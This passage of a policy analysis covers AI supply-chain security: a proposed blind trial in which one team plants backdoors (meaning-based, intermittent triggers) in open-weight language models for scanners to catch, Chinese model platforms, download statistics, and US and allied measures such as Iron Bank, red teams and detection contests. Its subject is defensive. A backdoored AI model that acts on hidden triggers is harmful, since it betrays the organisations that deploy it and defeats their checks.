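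A large blind trial would provide much better evidence than the current tests. An independent laboratory could ask one team to plant backdoors in leading open-weight models. This team would know how the scanners work and could edit the weights directly, base triggers on the meaning of the input, and make backdoors that activate only some of the time. A second team would scan these models mixed with clean ones that developers had retrained for ordinary purposes. Showing with 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate was below 1% would require testing about 300 clean models with no false alarms.

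If scanners caught nearly every backdoor under those conditions, a bank could test Alibaba's Qwen models and rely much less on guesses about what Chinese intelligence might ask of the company. The strongest evidence against detection would be a proof that someone can plant a fully hidden backdoor in a large language model trained in the usual way. Buyers would then have to trust the maker or find a way to verify the training itself, including its random numbers. Poor results in the trial would leave the question open, because someone might build a better scanner.

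## Whether restricting access leads rivals to build their own platforms

Lohn warned that restricting rivals' access would lead them to build their own platforms, and he saw Gitee as China's response to the sanctions on GitHub. He was partly right, but the order of events is more complicated than he suggests.

### What GitHub restricted and later restored

In July 2019 GitHub stopped developers in Iran, Syria and Crimea from using paid accounts and private projects, which only invited people can see. GeekWire reports that service was also restricted in Cuba and North Korea. Nat Friedman, then GitHub's chief executive, said that public projects stayed open to developers everywhere. An Iranian programmer could still download TensorFlow but could no longer work on private projects on GitHub.

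GitHub's *Global software collaboration in the face of sanctions* (2019) says that some other companies had blocked sanctioned countries altogether. If GitHub had locked someone's private project, it let them recover the contents by making the project public. Under its trade policy, users still under restriction cannot download or delete a locked project. The company applies the rules according to where a person seems to be, not their nationality. It infers location partly from internet addresses and payment records, so it has to monitor all users to identify those it must restrict.

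Most of the restrictions have since ended. GitHub's *Advancing developer freedom* (2021) announced that the US government had licensed the company to offer all its services in Iran, free and paid. Cuban developers can generally use the site too. The United States relaxed its export controls on Syria in September 2025, according to *U.S. Continues to Ease and Clarify Restrictions on Syria* (2025), and GitHub then reopened private and paid services there. North Koreans still have no access, and developers in Crimea, Donetsk and Luhansk have only limited free services for non-commercial use.

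There is some evidence from Iran for the process Lohn had in mind. The Center for Human Rights in Iran's *U.S. Government, Companies Can Do More to Promote Internet Freedom in Iran* (2021) describes how Iranians without access to foreign services had to rely largely on domestic ones, which the state could monitor and censor. This harmed dissidents most. But these were everyday tools and services, and none became a rival to GitHub.

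### Why China backed its own platforms

China was never among the countries GitHub restricted. The site had about 7.3 million users there in 2021, the most outside the United States, according to an estimate in TechRadar's *China's answer to GitHub is under fire for censorship*. China therefore supported Gitee because it feared losing access to GitHub, not because it had lost it.

In 2019 Chinese developers began to worry about losing GitHub, as Borak reports in *China pins its hopes on Gitee as an open source alternative*. In August that year, shortly after GitHub's announcement, the Huawei executive Wang Chenglu warned that without its own open-source community China's software industry would be "very vulnerable to uncontrollable factors" (TechPowerUp, 2020). Huawei had particular reason to worry, because the US government was already cutting it off from American technology. In May 2020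 China's industry ministry invited bids to build a code-hosting platform, which Interconnected's *Can You Nationalize Open Source* calls perhaps its first concrete step in open source. In July the ministry chose a group of ten organisations that included Huawei and Gitee's operator.

Lohn's account needs correcting on one point, because the GitHub restrictions came before the ministry's support for Gitee but after the site's launch in about 2013. The Chinese government apparently blocked GitHub that same year, and Kai-Fu Lee, the former head of Google China, spoke out against the block, according to Slashdot's *China's Ministry of IT Picks Gitee*. Chinese developers therefore already had a reason to host their code in China that was unrelated to US policy.

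Beijing also had a reason to want domestic platforms, since it can supervise them more easily. In 2022 Gitee temporarily closed its open-source projects to the public so that it could review all their code, as South China Morning Post's *Gitee, China’s answer to GitHub, to review all code* reports. A government that screens what people publish would want a domestic host even if no foreign host had threatened to leave.

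ModelScope's connection with American restrictions is weaker still. It started in November 2022, more than three years after GitHub's announcement, and Alibaba had good commercial reasons to create it. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Global Value and Practical Exploration of the AI Open Source Ecosystem*, a report from ModelScope itself, describe the site as non-profit and say it has given users over 100 million hours of free computing. But Alibaba also sells cloud computing, and a developer who learns on free machines may later pay for more.

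### How far the Chinese platforms reach

Gitee ended 2020 with more than 6 million users and 15 million projects, according to Programmer DD's *What the 2020 Gitee Open‑Source Report Reveals About China's Coding Trends*. The number of open-source projects on the site had risen by 192% in a year. Either fear of American sanctions or the ministry's support could explain that growth. Even so, Gitee's total number of users in 2020 was smaller than GitHub's number in China a year later. Gitee's operator says its membership has since more than doubled, but the South China Morning Post described its use in 2022 as "largely confined to China".

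There is better evidence that ModelScope has foreign users, though nobody has published how many. Shanghai Jiao Tong University's *Open-Source AI* (2025) reports that the platform's 16 million developers come from more than 30 countries, which could mean a few dozen foreigners or millions. Dai and colleagues call the site's 25 million users "global" without saying where they live.

Alibaba's own models are a better guide to where foreign demand goes. CCPIT's *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026) puts Qwen's downloads at just over 3 billion on all platforms since its launch, including 2.045 billion from Hugging Face in 2026 alone. If the platforms count downloads in roughly the same way, about two-thirds of all Qwen downloads went through an American site in less than eight months, even though Alibaba has its own repository.

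### Whose models people download

赖 gives the Chinese share of models on Hugging Face as 41%. That figure appears to come from a review that Hugging Face published in March 2026, but there it is the Chinese share of downloads over the past year. daily.dev's *China is winning the open source AI race* gives the American share for the same period as 36.5%.

A country's share of downloads can be very different from its share of models, because downloads are concentrated in a few models. *Economies of Open Intelligence* found that 2,875 models, about a third of one percent of those it studied, accounted for 49.6% of all downloads. A country could reach 41% of downloads with a few thousand popular models and almost none of the other 3 million.

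*Economies of Open Intelligence*, the best study of downloads, gives China a much smaller share. Chinese developers' models made up 17.1% of downloads between August 2024 and August 2025, and Americans' made up 15.8%. It was the first year in which China led. The study counts each user at most once a day per model and includes only models less than a year old, because old software keeps downloading old models that nobody uses. For example, a popular program for running language models automatically downloads a small Meta model whenever its developers test their code.

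The same researchers run a public dashboard, which uses less precise data. The Decoder's *China wins the open model race* reports the dashboard's shares as 44.2% for China and 27.9% for the United States. The paper describes the dashboard's results as "slightly different", but 44% is far above the paper's 17%. Repeat downloads probably explain much of the gap. The dashboard's total for China alone is 2.7 billion downloads, more than the 2.2 billion from all countries in the paper's five-year dataset.

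| Source | What it counts | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Economies of Open Intelligence* | Models under a year old, to August 2025, without repeat downloads | 17.1% | 15.8% |
| The public dashboard, in The Decoder | Popular new models in 2025 | 44.2% | 27.9% |
| Hugging Face and daily.dev | Downloads in the year to February 2026 | 41% | 36.5% |
| *The ATOM Report* | About 1,500 leading language models, November 2023 to March 2026 | 56% | 35% |

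The results also depend on who is credited with a modified model. In the first row, 57.6% of downloads belong to individuals or to international groups with no home country. One of these groups had 16.4% of all downloads. It repackages other people's models to run on ordinary computers. If it repackages Qwen, downloads of that version count as international, not Chinese.

*The ATOM Report* gives China the largest lead because it leaves out image generators and other models that don't produce text. Much of that lead comes from very small models. Six small Qwen models had 32.9 million downloads in February 2026, about as many as all models from OpenAI, Nvidia, Mistral and three Chinese companies combined. Automated tests tend to use small models and may download them repeatedly, so download counts may overstate how widely these models are used. This is less of a problem for the report's figures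 on derived models, since someone has to make each one. China's share of new derived models reached 70% that month.

China is ahead in all four counts, but none supports a precise figure. Chinese developers now appear to make more of what people download from Hugging Face than American developers do, and probably most of the language models downloaded there.

### An American platform that carries Chinese models

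Lohn wanted the United States to lead in both making and distributing these resources, and treated the two as one position. American organisations still run the main repositories, with all the powers that this gives them, but they no longer make most of the popular language models hosted there.

When GitHub restricted Iranians, developers elsewhere lost very little. But if the US government ordered Hugging Face to drop Chinese models, as some of the proposed bans might lead it to do, Alibaba would lose its main route to foreign users, and a developer in Brazil or Germany would lose access there to the models she uses most. The same files are on ModelScope, so the order would give her a very good reason to open an account there, which she has little reason to do today. It could therefore bring ModelScope large numbers of foreign users, which the site has apparently not attracted so far.

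Chinese companies are also vulnerable, because they depend on Hugging Face, an American business, to reach their foreign audience. They gain by staying as long as it treats them fairly. If they began to doubt that it would, they could draw users away without leaving the site by releasing new versions on ModelScope a few weeks earlier.

### The withdrawal of Anthropic's models

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic, an American company, withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare. These were closed models that customers used over the internet, so customers had no copies to run themselves. A company in Paris that had built a product on them had to find a replacement or wait, without knowing how long the wait would be.

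Allied governments responded mainly with statements. The European Union renewed its talk of digital sovereignty, and the Emirati official Omran Sharaf told Axios it was "too early to tell" what such decisions would mean for American technology abroad. Remler said the whole industry was "kind of frozen in place" until a more coherent policy appeared. Within weeks of the order, Saif Khan forecast a marginal shift towards Chinese open-weight models.

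The available figures don't show that buyers moved in response to the withdrawal. *The ATOM Report* found that Chinese models' share of open-model use on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many models, had already risen from 2.8% to 72.7% in the 14 months to January 2026, five months before the withdrawal. OpenRouter's users are also an unusual group, and *Economies of Open Intelligence* rejected its data as too skewed to rely on.

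According to an August Hugging Face report quoted by Constellation Research, developers added roughly 180 to 210 new models derived from Qwen every day throughout the first seven months of 2026. A rush away from American models in the second half of June should have pushed the number above that range. But this count would not include a bank that rented Qwen from a cloud provider, and any ministry that changed its plans would probably take longer than seven weeks to act on them.

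Price is a simpler explanation for the earlier growth, since buyers could have chosen Qwen because it was cheap, regardless of what the Commerce Department did. Emily Weinstein, a former Commerce Department official, told Axios that China can offer models, and often the infrastructure to run them, free or at much lower cost.

Buyers who fear another withdrawal have a reason to prefer a model that runs on their own computers, and some of those models are American rather than Chinese. By *The ATOM Report*'s measure, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super had 17 to 20 times the downloads expected for models of their size. Other buyers may prefer a model from their own country, and allies were looking for alternatives well before June. South Korea named five companies in mid-2025 to build national models, and by February 2026 three Korean models were trending on Hugging Face at once.

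### Whether rivals would have built them anyway

The timing supports the view that China would have built its own platforms whatever the United States did, since Gitee came before the sanctions dispute. ModelScope also had a wealthy sponsor with a commercial interest in it. China has 26% of the world's software developers, according to figures cited by Dai and colleagues, and a market that large would probably support a local repository in any case.

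A more modest version of Lohn's claim is that American sanctions turned an existing website from a business into a national project, whatever its origins. Programmers already found the site convenient, but within a year of GitHub's announcement the ministry was paying to make it independent of foreigners. The evidence fits this version fairly well for Gitee and poorly for ModelScope.

The weakening that Lohn predicted has also happened differently from how he feared. Few people outside China seem to download from the Chinese sites that worried him. But China could now use those sites if Washington cut off its access to American platforms, so the threat of a cut-off gives Washington less leverage than it did in 2019, even though hardly anyone has switched.

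Monthly figures from Gitee for 2018 to 2021 would help show whether it grew because developers feared losing GitHub or because the state supported it. If new accounts and uploads jumped in August 2019, fear of losing GitHub would be the likely cause, because the ministry did not invite bids until May 2020. A jump only after that date would suggest that state support mattered more, and steady growth throughout would count against both explanations. The 2013 block is a useful comparison because it shows how developers behave when their own government interrupts access.

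Syria could provide another test. If developers there moved their private work to local or Chinese hosts, activity since GitHub reopened private access in 2025 should show whether they came back. GitHub publishes yearly and quarterly counts of public activity by country, but Syrians never lost access to public projects, so the test requires data on private activity, which only GitHub has.

The data on the events of June 2026 don't show where downloaders live. Every national share in the table refers to the country of a model's maker, so a download of Qwen adds to China's total whether it comes from a French company replacing an Anthropic model or a student in Shanghai. Hugging Face could count French downloads of Qwen for May, June and July from its own logs, and ModelScope could publish its foreign users by month, but neither has done so.

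## Government measures to secure distribution

Governments can also try to make distribution safer without cutting anyone off. All the recommendations in Lohn's 2021 brief aim to do this, except the advice to stay dominant. The table shows what became of each recommendation, but it doesn't measure Lohn's influence, because some of this work began before he wrote the brief and officials had other reasons for much of the rest.

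| Lohn's recommendation | Position by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Fund research into new attacks | Continued, notably through TrojAI |
| Employ staff who understand these supply chains | Partly met by chief AI officers in the intelligence agencies and a duty to train Pentagon staff |
| Track who makes and distributes resources | Partly met by a report Congress ordered on AI risks at the Pentagon, including foreign models |
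| List the most critical components | Intelligence agencies must identify AI systems they can share, a narrower task |
| Keep a repository of known-good versions | Exists for ordinary software, with rules that suit model weights badly |
| Run detection contests | TrojAI grew from simple image models to language models |
| Set up red teams | Agencies have relevant experts, but the public record says little about supply-chain exercises |
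| Pay to clean up shared resources | A grant to Python's foundation fell through, and companies gave money instead |
| Agree which targets are off limits | General UN norms from 2015 come closest |
| Stay dominant without driving rivals away | American policy adopted the first half and wavered on the second |

### The advice of eight agencies

Australia's cyber agency, the Australian Signals Directorate, published the most detailed official advice, *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, in October 2025. It expanded the text in March 2026 with seven partners from Canada, Singapore, South Korea, Japan, New Zealand, Britain and the United States. The American partner, the National Security Agency, listed the document among its own guidance on 13 March, so American defence contractors and Australian infrastructure companies now get the same advice.

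The revised version tells organisations to require a bill of materials for AI systems and to keep a registry of the model versions they have tested and approved. They should also scan outside data on an isolated machine and bring it into their own systems only if it passes. If the developer of the review-sorting program worked at a company that followed this advice, her Kaggle reviews would be scanned before she could use them, and she could install only the version of Qwen that her colleagues had approved.

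These measures work against a distributor that swaps files and against contributors who upload malicious ones, as long as the tests can detect the problem. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners admit that the effectiveness of the available tools "can be hard to verify". The October version cited research in which around 25% of organisations had been victims of data poisoning, but the March version says only "several organisations". The agencies gave no reason for the change, but it was sensible because a company that can't detect poisoned data can't report it reliably in a survey.

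The guidance is voluntary, so each organisation decides which measures are worth the cost. A bank can afford isolated machines and staff to run them, but a five-person start-up probably can't. Sherman (2025) supports some of this flexibility in *Securing data in the AI supply chain*, warning that a "one-size-fits-all" approach to AI data can focus on one kind of data and neglect others.

### What the law requires of suppliers

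The Pentagon can make such advice compulsory for companies that want its contracts, and the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025, requires it to do so. According to the text in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), the defence secretary must write a security framework that covers data poisoning, tampering, theft and disloyal staff, and then impose it on contractors. The framework applies to a model's weights, code and training data, and to the software that evaluates the model. *CMMC for AI?* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Crowell & Moring, explains that the framework will become part of the Pentagon's purchasing rules and its certification scheme for contractors' cybersecurity.

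These duties apply only to companies that have an agreement with the department to develop, deploy, store or host AI. If a contractor downloads Qwen from Hugging Face for free, only the contractor has to meet the standard. The law therefore makes contractors more careful but doesn't change how the main repositories operate.

Section 1513 sets no deadline for the framework. It requires the department to weigh the security benefits against the harm of slowing AI down, which the current leadership is very keen to avoid. Courtney (2026), in *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, describes a January 2026 memorandum from Pete Hegseth, the department's head, as a mandate for "wartime speeds of AI adoption". ARI, which lobbied for the section, argues in *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA* that the rules will reward suppliers who build security in from the start. They may, but the department hasn't written the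 standard yet, so suppliers can't build to it.

Other sections do set deadlines. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025) requires a department-wide policy on AI security within 180 days, which meant by 16 June 2026. It also requires a report to congressional committees by 31 August on unauthorised AI software and models from countries of concern. A Pentagon team has until June 2027 to set standards for assessing models, according to WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025). The act doesn't require the department to publish the report, so outsiders may struggle to judge how much has changed.

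The same law provides for chief AI officers in the intelligence agencies, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6602* (2025). It also requires testing standards for widely available models that the agencies use, according to Tech Policy Press' *The Good, Bad, and Really Weird AI Provisions*.

Europe's nearest equivalent, the Cyber Resilience Act of 2024, covers far more companies because it applies to most software and connected devices sold in the European Union. As adopted, it requires manufacturers to keep a software bill of materials from December 2027. This inventory only has to list the components that a product uses directly, so NumPy could be missing if it arrived with another package. According to the act's preamble, hosting software on an open repository does not by itself count as putting it on the market, so PyPI would not take on a manufacturer's duties by delivering other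 people's packages. The EU's AI Act also requires makers of high-risk systems to guard against poisoned data and tampered pretrained models. Like the American rules, both laws put most of the burden on the companies that build products.

### Inventories and the most critical components

Lohn wanted inventories partly so that the government could find out which resources its critical systems share. Security engineers don't have time to examine every resource, and developers keep releasing new versions, so he proposed that the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies list the datasets, models and libraries that appear most often in critical systems.

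If 500 military programmes each submitted an inventory of their software, an analyst could count how many used each component, giving more weight to a targeting system than to a canteen's stock program. NumPy would probably rank near the top, although few programme managers would think to name it. In 2019 researchers found a flaw in NumPy that let attackers run any code, rated 9.8 out of 10 for severity. Officials with such a list would have known which programmes to warn first.

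Software can generate most of an inventory automatically, so most of the effort goes into tracing datasets and older models whose makers kept poor records. The inventory would not stop any attack by itself. Publishing it would help volunteers find the projects that need support, but would also help hostile governments choose targets. Keeping it secret would avoid this problem but make it of little use to the people who maintain the components.

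Government measures to secure distribution are incomplete. NSA helped write an updated guide to software inventories with the cybersecurity agency CISA, according to NSA's *Press Releases & Statements*. Section 1513 covers weights and data but doesn't mention an inventory. Section 6602 calls for intelligence agencies to identify AI systems that others could reuse. This could save money but wouldn't identify the shared library whose failure would do the most damage.

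### Iron Bank, the Pentagon's repository of checked software

A government that knows which components matter can also supply checked copies of them. The Pentagon does this for ordinary software through Iron Bank, which predates Lohn's brief. Iron Bank's *Frequently Asked Questions* says it offers more than 1,000 containers, packages that hold a program and the other software it needs to run. The Pentagon pays for the service, which is free for contributors and users.

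Suppliers largely determine what is in Iron Bank, because companies and open-source projects submit their own software. Only the owner of a commercial product may submit it, and someone has to support the software after it is accepted. Iron Bank can refuse any container for any reason, but the Pentagon still gets the software that suppliers offer, which may not be the software its critical systems depend on most.

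Iron Bank doesn't accept finished containers from contributors. It builds each one from declared parts on machines without internet access, and checks outside files against hashes that the contributor supplies. Automated tools then look for known flaws, viruses and passwords left in the files. The system also produces an inventory, a signature and a risk score. Iron Bank's *Verification Process* adds a staff review, although most containers can become available before anyone has reviewed every finding.

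These checks are better at finding known problems than new ones. Iron Bank does not run the programs or analyse their source code. The password that attackers hid in Juniper's firewalls looked like ordinary debugging code, so a scanner for known flaws might have missed it. Iron Bank's *Understanding the Pipeline* notes that the check of a program's dependencies currently does not block publication. For these reasons, Iron Bank leaves each military programme to decide whether a container is safe enough to use.

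To keep software up to date, Iron Bank rebuilds containers every 24 hours and checks for new flaws every 12. Contributors must submit an update no later than the day they release it publicly. The update becomes available on Iron Bank as soon as it passes the automated checks, and the contributor can explain any new findings afterwards.

Iron Bank's same-day rule helps when an update repairs a flaw but is dangerous when attackers have written the update. It also conflicts with PyPI's advice to wait three days before installing a new release. If Iron Bank had carried LiteLLM in March 2026, the rule could have brought in one of the malicious versions before any scanner recognised it. A sensible repository would delay ordinary updates and speed up urgent repairs, after checking them more closely.

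When a scan finds a flaw, the contributor has to explain it and then fix it or reduce the danger. Iron Bank's *Acceptance Baseline Criteria* sets the deadlines:

| Severity | Time to explain | Time to fix or reduce the danger |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | 5 days | 15 days |
| High | 10 days | 35 days |
| Medium | 30 days | 180 days |
| Low | 60 days | 360 days |

A missed deadline can make a container "non-compliant", but it doesn't remove the file. Contributors can hide old versions from the public catalogue but can't delete them, because some military systems can't move to the latest version. This is reasonable for a minor bug, but if an old version turned out to contain a backdoor, existing users could keep downloading it.

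Iron Bank reduces the Pentagon's risk of an outside distributor swapping a file or refusing service. It also gives the Pentagon some of a distributor's powers. Users need an account to download anything, so the operator can see who downloads what, and foreign organisations need case-by-case approval. A French ministry that left Hugging Face for Iron Bank would be more dependent on the US government.

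### What a repository of models would need

Iron Bank's rules don't suit large models. They limit each container to 20 gigabytes and prohibit containers used only to move files. Even at half a byte per parameter, Kimi K3 would take up 1.4 terabytes, or 70 times the limit. Iron Bank is also available only at a low security level, although its operators are working on versions for more sensitive systems.

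The Pentagon wants a choice of models on its classified networks. Emil Michael, its technology chief, told Breaking Defense (2026) that it was "irresponsible to be reliant on any one partner", so the department had signed up several suppliers, including, for the first time, open-source ones. US Cyber Command, which runs military operations in computer networks, wants to be able to use any model its operators need, even a Chinese one, according to Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026). Somebody has to check those models before they go on a sensitive network, and checking each model once for all units would take less work than having every unit check it separately.

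Lohn proposed that NIST write the rules for a repository of models. He wanted researchers to score each resource by their confidence in its security, as Google does for its own projects. A score is better than a label such as "known-good" because no scanner can rule out a backdoor. Each score should include its date and the tests behind it, so users can tell when a better scanner has made the result obsolete.

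The repository's staff would choose models from the list of critical components. They would confirm the maker's signature, scan the files for ordinary malware, test the model for backdoors, and measure how easily strangers could hijack an agent built on it. They would then sign the approved files and publish the results. Storage would cost far less than the hardware and specialists needed to test a model as large as K3.

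Model weights don't decay, but users want new models every few months. Approving one version of Qwen would give little assurance about the next version, or about the many models that other people have made from Qwen. A repository that tested 50 models thoroughly would cover a tiny part of what developers download. If approval took six months, many developers would go back to Hugging Face.

A flaw in a model is also harder to repair than one in a program, because the model's maker usually has to retrain it and the new version then needs testing, while a programmer may be able to change a few lines of code. If researchers found a backdoor in an approved version of Qwen, the repository would mark that version as unsafe and warn everyone who had downloaded it. Those users would search their inventories for affected systems and switch to another approved model. The repository would therefore need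 at least two suitable models for each important job, preferably from different makers. It would also need download records to warn users, but these would show the operator what users were interested in.

Other governments could avoid relying on one repository by accepting its test results without using its servers. If NIST published signed test results and hashes, a French ministry could check a model from any mirror against them and run its own tests where it disagreed with the results. The registry of approved versions in the Australian guidance is similar, but each organisation has to decide for itself what to approve.

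### Red teams and detection contests

A red team attacks its own side's systems to find weaknesses before an enemy does. It could upload a harmless package under a misleading name and count how many government departments installed it, much as an undergraduate did in 2016. It could also place an altered model on an internal mirror and see whether anyone checked the signature. These exercises test staff and procedures, which matter as much as scanners because many attackers get in with stolen accounts or familiar names.

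Lohn wanted NSA, Cyber Command and CISA to consider setting up such teams. He expected a shortage of staff because few people have both AI expertise and red-team skills. The government has some of the necessary expertise in NSA's AI Security Center, which worked with CISA, the FBI and allied agencies on data-security advice that recommends signatures and provenance records, according to ExecutiveGov. It is hard to tell how many red-team exercises agencies run, because they have good reason to keep the results secret.

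Contests can improve the scanners. When Lohn wrote his brief, TrojAI was the only contest he could find for detecting attacks on pretrained models. He wanted other departments to run similar contests, with shared datasets for comparing methods. Training the test models is expensive, but organisations outside the government, such as a bank or a foreign ministry, can also use the winning methods without having to trust the organiser's repository.

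Public research funding has helped before by uncovering attacks that defenders need to know about to design a test. Lohn credits IARPA, DARPA and the Office of Naval Research, among others, with funding the work behind the BadNets and Poison Frogs attacks. Critics might object that the government was paying people to invent weapons, but anyone else could have discovered these attacks.

### Paying the people who maintain shared software

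Ordinary work such as replacing old passwords and reviewing new packages could prevent many attacks, but volunteers often have no time for it, as the case of event-stream's tired maintainer showed. Lohn therefore wanted Congress to authorise grants for securing machine learning resources, including work to identify trusted contributors. He pointed out that Congress had already authorised similar spending on general cybersecurity. The grants would help repositories regardless of who owned them, and a government could fund the work without taking control of them.

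The Python Software Foundation's experience shows how such a grant can fail. In January 2025 the foundation applied to the National Science Foundation's open-source software security programme, according to SQ Magazine. The agency recommended it for $1.5 million over two years to fix "structural vulnerabilities in Python and PyPI". Only 36% of new applicants succeed on their first attempt, according to a foundation statement quoted by Harihareswara, a software consultant.

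The foundation withdrew its proposal in October because the agreement would have required it to affirm that it would not run programmes that "advance or promote DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion), or "discriminatory equity ideology", in violation of federal anti-discrimination law. The foundation was worried about how the government would interpret this clause, though a defender could argue that it banned only illegal discrimination. Willison (2025) explains in *The PSF has withdrawn a $1.5 million proposal* that the foundation's lawyers thought the condition would apply to everything it did. If officials later found a breach, they might demand back money the foundation had already spent.

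Willison, who sits on the board and voted to withdraw, calls that an "existential risk" for an organisation with an annual budget of less than $6 million. In *The PSF has withdrawn a $1.5 million proposal*, the Python Software Foundation says it also put its community and values ahead of the money.

Willison (2026) reports in *Anthropic invests $1.5 million in the Python Software Foundation* that on 13 January 2026 Anthropic promised the foundation the same amount over the same period. The foundation plans to use the money for tools that review every package uploaded to PyPI, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic backs Python Software Foundation security work with $1.5 million*. PyPI's existing checks mostly begin after someone reports a problem. The foundation also wants to collect known malware to test the tools, and expects other repositories to be able to use the results.

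The sum is small for a service of PyPI's size. At PyPI's 2025 volume, $750,000 a year is about 29 cents per million requests. In March 2026 the Linux Foundation (2026) also announced $12.5 million for open-source security from seven donors, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. In April Anthropic gave another $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation (2026), which supports many widely used open-source projects.

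Private money replaced the lost grant within three months, which supports relying on companies. But Anthropic could stop paying after two years, and donors will favour projects they use. Public funding can also work without this kind of dispute. According to a contributor to the Python foundation's forum, a German government fund pays the salary of Python's release manager. A government that wants safer repositories would do better to attach security conditions, such as regular audits, and leave the recipient's other work alone.

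### Placing some targets off limits

Lohn also wanted the US government to start international talks about which shared machine learning resources governments should not attack. He suggested beginning with datasets and models for self-driving cars, because tampering with them would mostly endanger civilians. An agreement might deter some governments and would give victims stronger grounds for responding.

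Existing rules are more general. In 2015 a group of government experts at the United Nations agreed on voluntary norms for how states should behave in cyberspace. Under one of them, states should take reasonable steps to protect the integrity of supply chains and to prevent the use of harmful hidden functions. This norm could apply to a backdoored model, but it doesn't mention models or datasets and has no means of enforcement. Diplomats can raise the subject in private, so it is hard to know whether the United States has proposed anything more specific.

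Separating civilian resources from military ones would be difficult. A dataset of street scenes is plainly civilian, but the same copy of NumPy can run in a car and in a missile. Governments could instead base a ban on how far an attack spreads, forbidding anyone to tamper with a public resource that thousands of uninvolved people download. This would protect PyPI and Hugging Face without requiring anyone to decide which packages are civilian. It would not cover the attack that most worries Lohn's supporters, in which a government alters only the copy sent to one ministry.

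Talks would cost little money, but a serious agreement would limit what the United States itself could do. Its intelligence agencies would have to give up using popular libraries against an enemy, which they might want to do one day. If they didn't, other governments would reasonably doubt the American promise. Governments would also need to identify who was behind an attack, which took months in the case of debug and chalk. A norm would have the least effect on North Korea, whose government already breaks many international rules.
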